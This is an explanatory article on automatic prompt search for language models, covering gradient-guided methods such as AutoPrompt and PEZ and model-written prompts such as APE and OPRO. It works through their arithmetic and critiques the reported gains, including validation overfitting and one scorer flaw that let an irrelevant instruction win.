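# Automatic Prompt Search for Language Models: Gradient-Guided Selection and Prompts Chosen by the Model

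## What a prompt is, and what it means to search for one

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. People steer it mainly through a prompt, the text that the model receives before the question it has to answer. Two prompts that ask for the same thing can produce different numbers of correct answers, and finding a good one by hand takes patience. Prompt optimisation uses an algorithm to do the searching. Since 2020 researchers have built two broad kinds of these algorithms. One kind uses the model's internals to compute which words in the prompt are worth changing, and the other asks a language model to write, criticise or choose the prompt.

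Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which a tokenizer cuts from raw text (Schaeffer and Koyejo, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, 2026). A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Spaces and capitals matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens.

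### One task, two wordings

Suppose a bank wants to sort incoming messages by what the customer needs. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset for this task, Banking77, with 13,083 customer queries and 77 possible labels. Keywords alone are not enough to choose the right label. A message asking for help finding a lost card belongs under "card lost", but a message asking whether a lost card still works now that the customer has found it belongs under "link to existing card".

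A language model can attempt this sorting without further training if its prompt contains the list of labels, the message and an instruction that states the task. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, start from the instruction "Classify the customer message." They also print a longer version, about eighty words, which a small Qwen model produced by repeatedly rewriting its own instruction. In this version, the model is instructed to choose "exactly one label from the provided list", prefer the most specific label, avoid broad categories such as "fee charged", and return only the label, without explanation.

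*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey, uses "prompt" for the complete input, including the customer message, and "template" for the reusable text with a gap for each new message. But in work on optimisation, "prompt" usually means the reusable part, since that is all the search can change.

A prompt may also contain worked examples, which are solved questions that show the model what the user wants. Papers also call them demonstrations or exemplars. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) shows a Banking77 prompt with no instruction, only three labeled messages and a fourth with its label missing. For example, the message "My physical card is not working" has the label "card not working". The model has to infer the task from these examples.

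Adding such text to a prompt to improve the answers is called prompt augmentation. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a sentence about China's capital that the model must finish. Augmentation puts finished sentences about the capitals of Great Britain and Japan before it. Both the choice of examples and their order affect the result.

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score or answers change when someone rewords the prompt without changing the task. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) says that a perfect model of the world would behave identically under logically equivalent phrasings. The score can change little even when many answers change. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) therefore count both the questions that a new wording repairs, R, and the questions that it breaks, G. The change in score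 depends on R − G, while the number of questions whose outcome changed, which they call churn, is R + G. For example, a rewording that repairs ten answers and breaks eight raises the score by two questions but changes the outcome of eighteen.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes prompt sensitivity in terms of minor changes to phrasing or structure that preserve the meaning. The long banking instruction does not fit this description fully, because it adds a rule (prefer the specific label) that the short one lacks. If it scores better, some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than the phrasing. Prompt optimisers keep any change that helps, without separating these two effects.

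### The objective, and why nobody can solve it exactly

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, state prompt optimisation as a maximisation problem. With the average written out as a sum, in the manner of *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026), it reads:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s\big(M(p,x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here p is a candidate prompt and 𝒫 is the set of all prompts that the search may consider. M is the target model, which answers the questions. There are n labelled examples, each a question x_i (a customer message) with its correct answer y_i (the right label). M(p, x_i) is the model's answer to the prompt p followed by the question, and s compares that answer with the correct one. For sorting messages, s is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the average is accuracy. "arg max" picks out the prompt with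 the largest average, which is called p*. If the short banking instruction leads to 150 correct labels out of 200 and another prompt leads to 160, their averages are 0.75 and 0.80, so the second prompt scores higher.

Other tasks need a different s. For code, s can record whether the program runs correctly, and for translation, how closely the output overlaps with a reference. The formula has no term for readability, so a string of gibberish that scores 0.81 ranks above both banking instructions.

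There are too many possible prompts to try them all. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^k different strings of k tokens, and *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) gives V as 151,643 for the Qwen 3 models. That makes about 8 × 10²⁵ possible prompts of five tokens, roughly the length of "Classify the customer message." A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need about two and a half billion years. For prompts as long as the eighty-word instruction, about 110 tokens, the count has around 570 digits. Limiting the search to worked examples still leaves too many candidates, since a pool of 10,000 labelled messages yields about a trillion ordered sets of three.

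Practical methods therefore test only a sample of possible prompts. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme in which a search starts from one or more seed prompts, generates variants, scores them, keeps the promising ones and repeats. The result is the best-performing prompt observed before the search stopped (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025), so a prompt that was never tried could still perform better than the "optimised" one.

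### Training, validation and test questions

Careful studies divide their labelled questions into three separate sets. The training set supplies the search with worked examples, errors for a model to criticise, or answers from which to compute a gradient. Studies compare candidate prompts on the validation set, so this is the set the formula averages over. They use the test set only after the search has ended, to give the chosen prompt its final score.

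Using test questions to search for a prompt can invalidate the result. Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller OpenAI models, and in a diagnostic run they deliberately included the test questions in the feedback. Accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld those questions.

Even with no leak, the validation score tends to overstate the winning prompt's accuracy. If a prompt with a true accuracy of 70% is tested on 16 questions, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 16) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Suppose we test four equally good prompts whose scores vary independently, and keep the one with the highest score. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 12 points better than it is. With 256 questions, the difference falls to about 3 points.

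In a real search, the candidates' scores share some of the same chance error, because the candidates are rewrites of one prompt and face the same questions. But real searches also reuse those questions every round. When Hu and Tang had Qwen models improve their own instructions this way, the final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Mitra and Mahmud found a smaller gap, even though their validation sets held only 14 to 32 questions each. Over 17 runs, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. Their runs stopped after at most three revisions, which left few candidates that could score well by chance.

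A small validation set can also hide a real difference between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports two prompts that tied at 16 correct out of 24 but scored 8.34 points apart on 120 new questions.

### Access to weights, or only to outputs

A gradient is the set of numbers saying how a small change in each input or parameter would change the loss. The loss measures error. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

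$$L=-\log P(y\mid p,x)$$

The loss is low when the model puts a high probability on "card lost" for the customer with the lost card. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set and that determine what the model computes from its input.

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. If a model has one input e, one weight w, and loss L = (we − 1)², the derivative of the loss with respect to the input is 2w(we − 1), which can't be evaluated without knowing w. In a real model, the calculation runs backwards through every layer and uses the weights of each. Someone without the weights could in principle estimate the derivative by changing e slightly and measuring the change in L, but an interface that accepts only text doesn't allow such small changes because tokens are discrete.

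That all-or-nothing quality also causes difficulty for people who have the weights. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the gradient describes changes to those numbers. The change it favours may lead to a point that corresponds to no token. Gradient-guided search, the approach of AutoPrompt in 2020, uses the gradient to suggest which real tokens to try. Liu and colleagues also describe continuous prompts, which are made by adjusting the vectors directly instead of choosing words, so they can't be typed into a text box.

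Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of model access for safety testing, which apply equally well to prompt search. With black-box access, a user sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind the output. White-box access gives a full view, including gradients.

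How a developer releases a model determines which search methods are possible on it. All of them work if the weights can be downloaded. If the model is available only through a paid interface, methods that read its outputs still work. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that some providers also return log-probabilities for the top few tokens, with cut-offs that differ between providers. OpenAI charges by the token for text use of its interface, so every trial costs money. A search that tests four candidates on 16 questions in each of 20 rounds needs 4 × 16 × 20 = 1,280 answers from the target model. With 256 questions instead of 16, it needs 20,480.

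### Four things to ask of a model

Methods that work from outputs alone often use a language model, called the optimiser model, to write or revise candidate prompts. The optimiser may be the target model or a different one. Hu and Tang mostly used a single model as both optimiser and target, while Mitra and Mahmud paired a strong optimiser with weaker targets. A self-written prompt is one that the target model composed for itself, and a self-chosen prompt is one that it picked from a set of options. "Using the model's own judgement" can mean any of four requests, which differ in the information available to the model.

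| Request | What the model receives | In the banking case |
|---|---|---|
| Write a prompt | A task description, some labelled questions, or both | Compose an instruction for sorting these messages |
| Criticise a prompt | A prompt, usually with errors that it led to | Explain why this instruction produced wrong labels |
| Choose without trying | Several prompts and no answers | Predict which instruction will sort more messages correctly |
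| Choose after seeing outputs | Several prompts and the answers each produced | Compare the labels and pick an instruction |

Ramnath and colleagues credit Honovich and colleagues (2023) with the first work in which a model inferred a readable instruction from a few solved examples. A model that writes instructions often criticises them too, but it doesn't have to. Hu and Tang gave their Qwen models the current instruction and four of its failures, then asked for a better instruction without asking for a written diagnosis first.

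The two kinds of choosing require different abilities. A model that chooses a prompt without testing it has to predict behaviour from the wording alone, and if the prompt is for its own use, it has to predict its own behaviour. A model that chooses after seeing outputs has to recognise good answers, which may be much easier. If it also sees the correct labels, it only has to count how many outputs match them.

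In many systems, a program rather than a model chooses the prompt, by running each candidate on the validation questions and keeping the top scorer. Ramnath and colleagues call task accuracy the most widespread form of feedback in the field. If a model writes twenty prompts and the program keeps the top scorer, a good result on the test set shows that the model wrote at least one good prompt, but is no evidence that the model could have picked out that prompt itself.

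## AutoPrompt: choosing prompt tokens with gradients

*AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient-guided prompt search, in which a program writes a prompt token by token, using the target model's gradients to decide which tokens are worth trying. Its results are now dated. The two models it used, BERT and RoBERTa, had 110 million and 355 million parameters, and they could fill in blanks but could not follow written instructions.

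Both are masked language models. Training hides some of the words in a text and adjusts the model's weights until it gives the missing words a high probability. To get an answer, a researcher writes a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and takes the token with the highest probability.

Shin and colleagues wanted to find out what language models such as BERT had already learned. The usual way to get good answers from BERT was fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples of the task, but this makes it hard to separate old knowledge from new. Prompting avoids that problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. However, a poorly worded prompt can produce a wrong answer even when the model contains the information. Shin and colleagues therefore treated a prompt's accuracy as a lower bound on how much knowledge the model contains, which a better prompt would raise.

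### Trigger tokens and label words

One of AutoPrompt's tasks was SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative. AutoPrompt adds a few extra tokens, called trigger tokens, to each review and puts a blank at the end. It searches for one set of trigger tokens to use with every review. With the best prompt for RoBERTa, the review "a real joy." becomes "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___."

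The model fills the blank with a word, but the task asks for a label. AutoPrompt therefore gives each label y a set of label words, V_y, and adds up their probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{w\in V_y}P(\text{blank}=w\mid x)$$

Suppose the positive words are "marvelous" and "philanthrop", with probabilities 0.05 and 0.01, and the negative words are "worse" and "incompetence", with 0.02 and 0.01. The totals are 0.06 and 0.03, so the prediction is positive. (The four words are real ones that the method found for RoBERTa. The probabilities are invented.)

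AutoPrompt finds label words in two steps. First, it trains a logistic classifier to predict the label from the vector that the model computes at the blank, which summarises the context. The model also has an output vector for every word in its vocabulary, and it gives a word a high probability when that word's output vector has a large dot product with the vector at the blank, so the two kinds of vector are comparable. Second, AutoPrompt feeds each word's output vector to the classifier in place of the vector at the blank, and keeps the highest-scoring words for each label. Not all of the choices look sensible. For BERT, one set of positive words included "partnership" alongside "extraordinary".

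### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

With the label words fixed, the search for trigger tokens runs as a loop.

1. Start with a placeholder in every trigger position.
2. Take one position. On a batch of training examples, compute the gradient of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the embedding there, that is, the vector that represents the token in that position.
3. Use the gradient to score every token in the vocabulary, and shortlist the k tokens with the highest scores.
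4. Put each shortlisted token into the prompt in turn, run the model on a second batch, and keep the token that gives the correct labels the highest probability.
5. Measure the new prompt on held-out development data, then go back to step 2. When the search ends, return the prompt that did best on the development data.

The score in step 3 is a first-order approximation. Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient. If the log-probability changed in a straight line as the embedding moved from e to e′, the swap would change it by

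$$\Delta\approx(e'-e)\cdot g = e'\cdot g - e\cdot g$$

The second term is the same for every replacement, so it doesn't affect the ranking. AutoPrompt drops it and scores each token by e′ · g. A token with a high score should lower the loss.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose embeddings have two dimensions instead of hundreds. The gradient is (0.5, −1), and there are three candidate tokens.

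| Candidate | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 0.5 |
| B | (0, −1) | 0.5 × 0 + (−1) × (−1) = 1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = −0.5 |

B ranks first and C last. With k = 2, the shortlist is B and A.

This method is fast because it scores the whole vocabulary with one gradient calculation and one dot product per token. Shin and colleagues say this takes about as much computation as a single forward and backward pass through the model. Trying every token directly would take tens of thousands of forward passes for each position. Before AutoPrompt, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) used the same approximation to find short phrases that push a model towards wrong answers, building on a method called HotFlip.

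### Why the shortlist still needs testing

A gradient describes the effect of moving an embedding a very small distance. Swapping one token for another moves it much further, so the linear estimate may be inaccurate. In the example, suppose the current token is at (0, 0) and the true change in log-probability at a point (x, y) is 0.5x − y − y². The gradient at (0, 0) is still (0.5, −1), so the scores are the same as before. But moving to B changes the log-probability by 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, while moving to A raises it by 0.5. A search that simply picked the top-scoring token would choose B and gain nothing. Running the model on both shortlisted tokens would show that A is better.

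Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how rough the score is in practice on Gemma 2 2B, a more recent model, while searching for text that strongly activates particular features inside the network. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 best-scoring tokens and recorded which ones helped. The helpful replacements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so within that shortlist a better score hardly made a token more likely to help, but the largest improvements clustered near the top. A shortlist therefore has a fair chance of containing a very good token, but the score alone can't identify it.

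Using a second batch in step 4 gives some protection against tokens that happen to suit only the first. But the search still changes one position at a time and keeps the best immediate result, so it may never find two tokens that help only in combination. Shin and colleagues call the method "sometimes brittle" for this reason.

### What AutoPrompt achieved in 2020

On SST-2, the search beat a handwritten prompt by 19 points on BERT and by 6 on RoBERTa. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors.

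| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 63.2 | 85.2 |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Linear probe | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.5 | 96.7 |

These gains don't measure the effect of wording alone. The handwritten prompt was "this movie was ___", with one label word for each sentiment, "terrible" and "fantastic". AutoPrompt could use up to five label words per sentiment, and the paper's appendix shows that going from one to three raised validation accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa. Changing the number of trigger tokens made little difference. The handwritten prompt also received less tuning. Shin and colleagues wrote it before running the search, to avoid bias, and did not refine it, while the search tried different shortlist sizes, label sets and prompt lengths over two days on eight graphics processors.

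Results on other tasks were mixed. RoBERTa with AutoPrompt reached 87.3% accuracy at judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, where guessing would give 50%. With a third, neutral option and equal numbers of each, accuracy was 69.3%. On two further datasets, one for paraphrase and one for entailment, neither handwritten nor searched prompts did much better than chance. Shin and colleagues also compared AutoPrompt with fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, but the conference paper's version of this experiment had a bug. In the corrected version, fine-tuning does better on sentiment, while AutoPrompt can do better on the sentence-pair task.

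AutoPrompt's results on factual recall attracted the most follow-up work. They were measured on LAMA, a benchmark in which a model completes statements about named people, places and things, covering 41 relations such as "place of birth" and "capital of". Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 facts outside the benchmark for each relation and used them to search for one prompt per relation. No label words were necessary, since the answer itself goes in the blank. BERT's top prediction was correct for 43.3% of the facts, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt per relation, and 31.1% for LAMA's handwritten prompts. The largest gains came on relations that are awkward to phrase. For the position that an athlete plays, the search produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is ungrammatical but contains many sporting words. For "was born in",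 the handwritten prompt did about as well as the one found by the search.

Nobody would write "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" by hand, and it is hard to tell from reading it why it works. Later experiments with nonsense strings address this question directly.

### Does the search find knowledge or add it?

Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated". That follows only if the correct answers came from BERT rather than the prompt. The search used up to 1,000 training facts per relation, so the prompt may contain some information about those facts.

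The training facts can help predict the test facts even though the two sets don't overlap. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed this by fitting a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often words in a name go with each answer, to AutoPrompt's training data. The classifier involves no language model, yet it got 24.6% of the LAMA facts right. Some answers are very common. In the data for "continent", for example, 72% of the answers are Antarctica. Others can be guessed from the name. An organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

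A five-token prompt is too short to store a thousand facts, but it can bias the model towards the most common answer. AutoPrompt's prompt for the relation "position held" includes the words "municipal" and "consecrated", and it makes BERT answer "bishop" for every test example. Shin and colleagues had barred proper nouns and correct answers from the prompt to try to prevent this kind of shortcut, but "consecrated" is neither. For six of the relations, AutoPrompt's prompt produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time.

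Zhong and colleagues tested how far a search can get without any knowledge in the model. They replaced BERT's word embeddings with random numbers and ran the search again, and AutoPrompt still found prompts that gave some correct answers. When they randomised all of the weights, it found none. This second result doesn't rule out that the search exploits the training data when run on the real BERT, because a random network is much harder to steer than a trained one.

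Their most informative test separates "easy" LAMA facts, which the naive Bayes classifier or a BERT with parts randomised before training on the same data could predict, from "hard" facts, which neither could. Compared with handwritten prompts, AutoPrompt raised accuracy from 41.5% to 68.2% on the easy facts, but only from 24.3% to 26.7% on the hard ones. Most of AutoPrompt's advantage is therefore on facts for which the training data could have supplied the answer.

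This doesn't prove that the training data supplied it. BERT may well encode the fact that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe, and a better prompt may have brought that out. But a gain of 2.4 points on the hard facts is weak support for the claim that BERT encoded far more facts than earlier prompts had shown. The objection matters when a researcher uses an optimised prompt's score as a measure of the model. It matters less to someone who only wants correct answers, since a prompt that carries information about the task is still useful for that purpose.

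### Later comparisons with handwritten prompts

AutoPrompt's lead over handwritten prompts also depended on the model. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, repeated the fact experiment on 15 models. On average, AutoPrompt scored 32.6% and LAMA's handwritten prompts 22.0%. On the smaller BERT, they scored 50.1% and 34.8%. But the handwritten prompts did better on GPT-2 Large, which predicts the next word instead of filling gaps (15.5% against 12.9%), and on the larger GPT-2 XL (17.0% against 15.4%).

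The failure on GPT-2 Large was at least partly a failure of the search, because better prompts existed that the model's gradients had not led to. When Rakotonirina and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the prompts that AutoPrompt had found for BERT, accuracy rose to 18.0%. Usually, though, moving a prompt to another model lowered accuracy. RoBERTa-large scored 44.1% with its own prompts and 37.8% with BERT's. It helped somewhat to split the algorithm between two models, using BERT's gradients to propose the shortlist and another model, T5, to test it. The resulting prompts averaged 29.5% over all 15 models, against 26.9% for prompts found with BERT alone.

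*Revisiting Automated Prompting* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct challenge to AutoPrompt for classification. It compared AutoPrompt, a second automatic method, handwritten prompts and plain fine-tuning on six datasets, with 8, 16, 100 or 1,000 training examples per class. Handwritten prompts did best in 13 of the 24 combinations of dataset and training size, and AutoPrompt beat them in only three. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, AutoPrompt scored 70.1% and the handwritten prompt 86.9%. With 1,000 examples per class, both scored about 92%.

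The label words may explain part of this. With eight examples per class, AutoPrompt's word for a positive review was "ASHINGTON", a fragment of "Washington", and its word for a negative one was "impunity". With 1,000 examples, it chose "Excellent" and "worse". A person can choose "good" and "bad" from what they already know of the language, but AutoPrompt has to find its label words from the training examples, and eight per class provide little evidence.

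Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about the original method. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model's weights with every prompt, whereas Shin and colleagues had kept them fixed. Zhou and colleagues also picked each handwritten prompt as the best of four to six candidates, so even the handwritten prompts involved a little searching. That second choice seems fair to me in practice, because trying half a dozen prompts takes far less computation than two days on eight processors.

 

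Other studies compared AutoPrompt with handwritten prompts on different tasks, and the better method varied. In *Dialogue for Prompting* (2023), handwritten prompts averaged 81.6% over four sentiment datasets and AutoPrompt 68.6%. In *RLPrompt* (2022), AutoPrompt averaged 54.1% and handwritten prompts 40.2% over four datasets that mostly ask for the topic or type of a text. A likely reason is that "It was good" is an obvious way to finish a review, while the right phrasing for sorting questions into six types is much less obvious.

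### Soft prompts and the way back to words

AutoPrompt is at a disadvantage because it accepts only real tokens. Continuous prompts, usually called soft prompts, don't have this restriction, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust their vectors by small amounts until the loss stops falling, without a shortlist. Zhong and colleagues built a soft prompt for the LAMA facts, called OptiPrompt, that raised BERT's accuracy to 48.6%, from 42.2% when they re-scored AutoPrompt's prompts. On the hard facts, OptiPrompt reached 33.0%, compared with AutoPrompt's 26.7%.

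A soft prompt cannot be typed, and it works only with the model it was trained with. The obvious remedy is projection, which replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding. In the two-dimensional example, a soft vector at (0.4, −0.9) is closest to token B at (0, −1), so projection would replace it with B.

Projection loses information that can matter, because infinitely many vectors project to B and the model can respond to them very differently. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts to do a task while staying close to a chosen text. They used 62 texts unrelated to the task, including a line of computer code. Across five classification datasets, the soft prompts generally projected back to almost exactly the chosen text, and accuracy fell by only about 2% or less relative to unrestricted soft prompts. You can therefore tell little about what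 a soft prompt does from the words nearest to it, and using those words as the prompt can give much worse results.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) proposed PEZ, a method that makes projection part of the search. PEZ maintains a set of continuous vectors. At every step, it projects them to real tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies that gradient to the continuous vectors. When the search ends, it discards the vectors and keeps the tokens.

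A one-dimensional example shows why the continuous copy helps. Suppose two tokens are at 0 and 1, the prompt starts at 0, and the gradient there gives a step of 0.2 towards 1. A method that projects after each step and saves only the result moves to 0.2, returns to 0, and repeats this forever. PEZ keeps the unprojected vector, which moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is 1 and the prompt changes.

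On SST-2 with GPT-2 Large, PEZ reached about 88%, compared with 80.8% for the bare template and 93.4% for a soft prompt. A simplified AutoPrompt that projects after each step and skips the shortlist got 87.6%, so accumulating small steps made little difference on the model used for the search. It made more difference when Wen and colleagues tested the prompts on the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, where the bare template scored 58.7%, the simplified AutoPrompt's prompts 65.3% and the best PEZ prompts 72.4%. The researchers left out the full AutoPrompt because testing every candidate at every position takes many forward passes.

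Researchers still refine these methods, often on small open models. *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025) combines a continuous representation with AutoPrompt's rule of accepting a change only if it helps. For classification, it reports results on GPT-2 Large and OPT-350M. On GPT-2 Large, the method scored 70.8% at sorting texts into 14 topics, against 67.0% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a descendant of AutoPrompt. On SST-2, the two methods scored within a quarter of a point of each other with the same model.

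BERT and RoBERTa could not write their own prompts, so the early experiments compared gradient-selected prompts with prompts written by people or found by other search programs. These experiments also relied on single-token answers, whose probability has a simple gradient. Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a later method, GReaTer, computes gradients through that reasoning.

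## APE and OPRO: a model writes its own instructions

AutoPrompt needs the target model's weights, and the prompts it finds are often gibberish. By 2022 some language models could write clear instructions, so researchers began using models to write prompts. In Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a model is given a few solved examples and generates an instruction that could have produced the answers. In Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), a model is given earlier instructions with their scores and tries to write a better one. Both methods use measured scores to choose among the instructions the model generates.

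### Guessing the instruction behind the examples

Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, gave a model five solved examples of a task and asked it to name the task. Their prompt describes someone giving a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend writing an output for each. It then lists the five pairs and ends with "The instruction was", so that the natural continuation is an instruction. In one task, where one input is "Sorry I messed up" and its output is "I apologise for my wrongdoings", the model completes the sentence with "translate the inputs into more formal language".

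Honovich and colleagues scored these guesses by giving each instruction to a model without the examples and measuring how well the model did the task, which they call execution accuracy. Over 24 tasks, instructions from the largest InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, averaged 43.6%. Instructions by people who had seen the same kind of prompt averaged 66.4%. None of the seven other models got above 8.8%. The original GPT-3, which also has 175 billion parameters, tended to continue with phrases like "The friend's output was:" instead of writing an instruction.

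Those figures come from a single guess per set of examples. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) took many guesses and kept the one that worked best. Their method, APE, works as follows.

1. Show the optimiser model a few solved examples and sample about 50 candidate instructions.
2. Run the target model with each candidate on a small random subset of the training questions, and compute a score.
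3. Drop the low scorers and test the rest on further questions.
4. Optionally, ask the model to reword the survivors without changing their meaning, and score the new versions too.
5. Return the instruction with the highest score.

The score can be accuracy or the log-probability of the correct answer. Log-probability carries more detail. If two instructions both lead to a wrong answer, but the target model gave the right answer a probability of 0.3 under one and 0.01 under the other, they get the same accuracy score, but the first gets a higher log-probability score. Accuracy still predicted test performance better across the 24 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues made it the default.

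The default version of APE leaves out the rewording step. Rewording raised the general quality of the candidates, but the top instruction tended to stay the same from round to round.

### One task from start to finish

In one of the 24 tasks, the model has to pick which of two sentences describes the cause. For "The soda went flat" and "The bottle was left open", the answer is the second sentence. The optimiser is given five such cases, without being told that the task is about causes, and has to complete "The instruction was".

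Zhou and colleagues tried several optimiser models on this task, always with InstructGPT as the target. The table shows the best instruction from each of four optimisers, with some wordings shortened.

| Optimiser model | Instruction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Write the sentence that comes first chronologically | 84% |
| Codex | Work out which sentence is the cause; if it is the first, write the first | 76% |
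| OPT-175B | No instruction, but some further examples of the task | 72% |
| GLM-130B | Read each sentence aloud | 48% |

The GLM instruction is worthless, since picking a sentence at random would be right half the time. The Codex instruction doesn't cover the case where the second sentence is the cause, but it still works fairly well. The winning instruction works without mentioning causes because a cause comes before its effect, and perhaps InstructGPT is better at putting two events in order than at reasoning about which one caused the other. A person asked to describe the task would probably write something closer to the Codex version.

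### How good is "human-level"?

Zhou and colleagues report that APE with InstructGPT matched or beat human-written instructions on all 24 tasks. The average of the middle half of the scores was 81.0% for APE and 74.9% for the human instructions.

The people, however, were asked by Honovich and colleagues to describe each task correctly, and they had no chance to see how a model scored with their instructions and try again. APE kept the best of about 50 attempts. When Zhou and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 4 to 128 on six tasks, accuracy kept rising, and it reached the human level at 64. So the result supports writing many instructions and testing them, but it is much weaker evidence that the model writes better instructions than a person does.

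Reaching the human level on 24 tasks also took some tuning. With earlier settings, APE reached it on 19. Zhou and colleagues changed the number of examples and candidates and re-ran the other five. On one of these, picking the animals out of a list, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 61.2%. On three of the five, APE still trailed the human instruction by a point or less, and the researchers counted these as matches.

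One of the wins, on a task that required a word rhyming with a given word, is spurious. The winning instruction was to write a function that returns the word with its first letter capitalised. It scored 100% because the scoring program accepted any rhyme, and every word rhymes with itself. A candidate instruction to write a rhyme scored 55%. When Zhou and colleagues added worked examples containing real rhymes, accuracy with the capitalising instruction fell to 3%, while accuracy with the rhyming instruction rose to 61%. The search selected instructions by their score, which did not measure whether they described the intended task.

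On 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, APE beat the default human prompt on 13, tied on four and lost on four. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and human experts score 100, APE raised the score for counting objects from 2 to 44 but lowered the score for detecting logical fallacies from 24 to 12. Most scores were low with either prompt.

APE's instructions also suited the model that had scored them. Instructions found with InstructGPT did much worse on the original GPT-3, and vice versa. GPT-3 is poor at following human instructions, but the search still found prompts that worked on it. For turning sentences into the passive voice, the best prompt consisted mostly of solved examples and scored 100%.

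The best-known APE prompt comes from a search for a phrase that makes a model reason well. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers is called chain-of-thought prompting, and the standard phrase for it is "Let's think step by step". Zhou and colleagues had InstructGPT solve problems with that phrase and discarded the solutions that reached wrong answers. They then searched for the phrase beginning with "Let's" that made the remaining solutions most probable. The search selected a phrase that began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and continued with words about being sure of the right answer. It raised InstructGPT's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, from 40.7% to 43.0%. On another model, the same phrase did much worse than the standard one.

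### OPRO: showing the model its earlier scores

When APE rewords an instruction, it gives the optimiser model only that instruction, without its score or the other instructions the search has tried. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, include this history in the model's prompt, which they call the meta-prompt. The meta-prompt contains up to 20 of the best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, and usually three solved questions that show where the new instruction will go. It ends with a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

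The optimiser answers this request eight times at each step. A program scores the eight new instructions on a fixed sample of training questions and adds them to the history before the next step. For GSM8K, the sample was 3.5% of the 7,473 training questions, or about 260. A full run of 200 steps can therefore produce 1,600 instructions and need more than 400,000 answers from the target model.

In one run on GSM8K, the search started from "Let's solve the problem", which had a training accuracy of 60.5%. By step 4 it had found "Let's break it down!" (71.3%), and by step 6 "Let's do the math!" (78.2%). The best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", came at step 107 and reached 80.2%.

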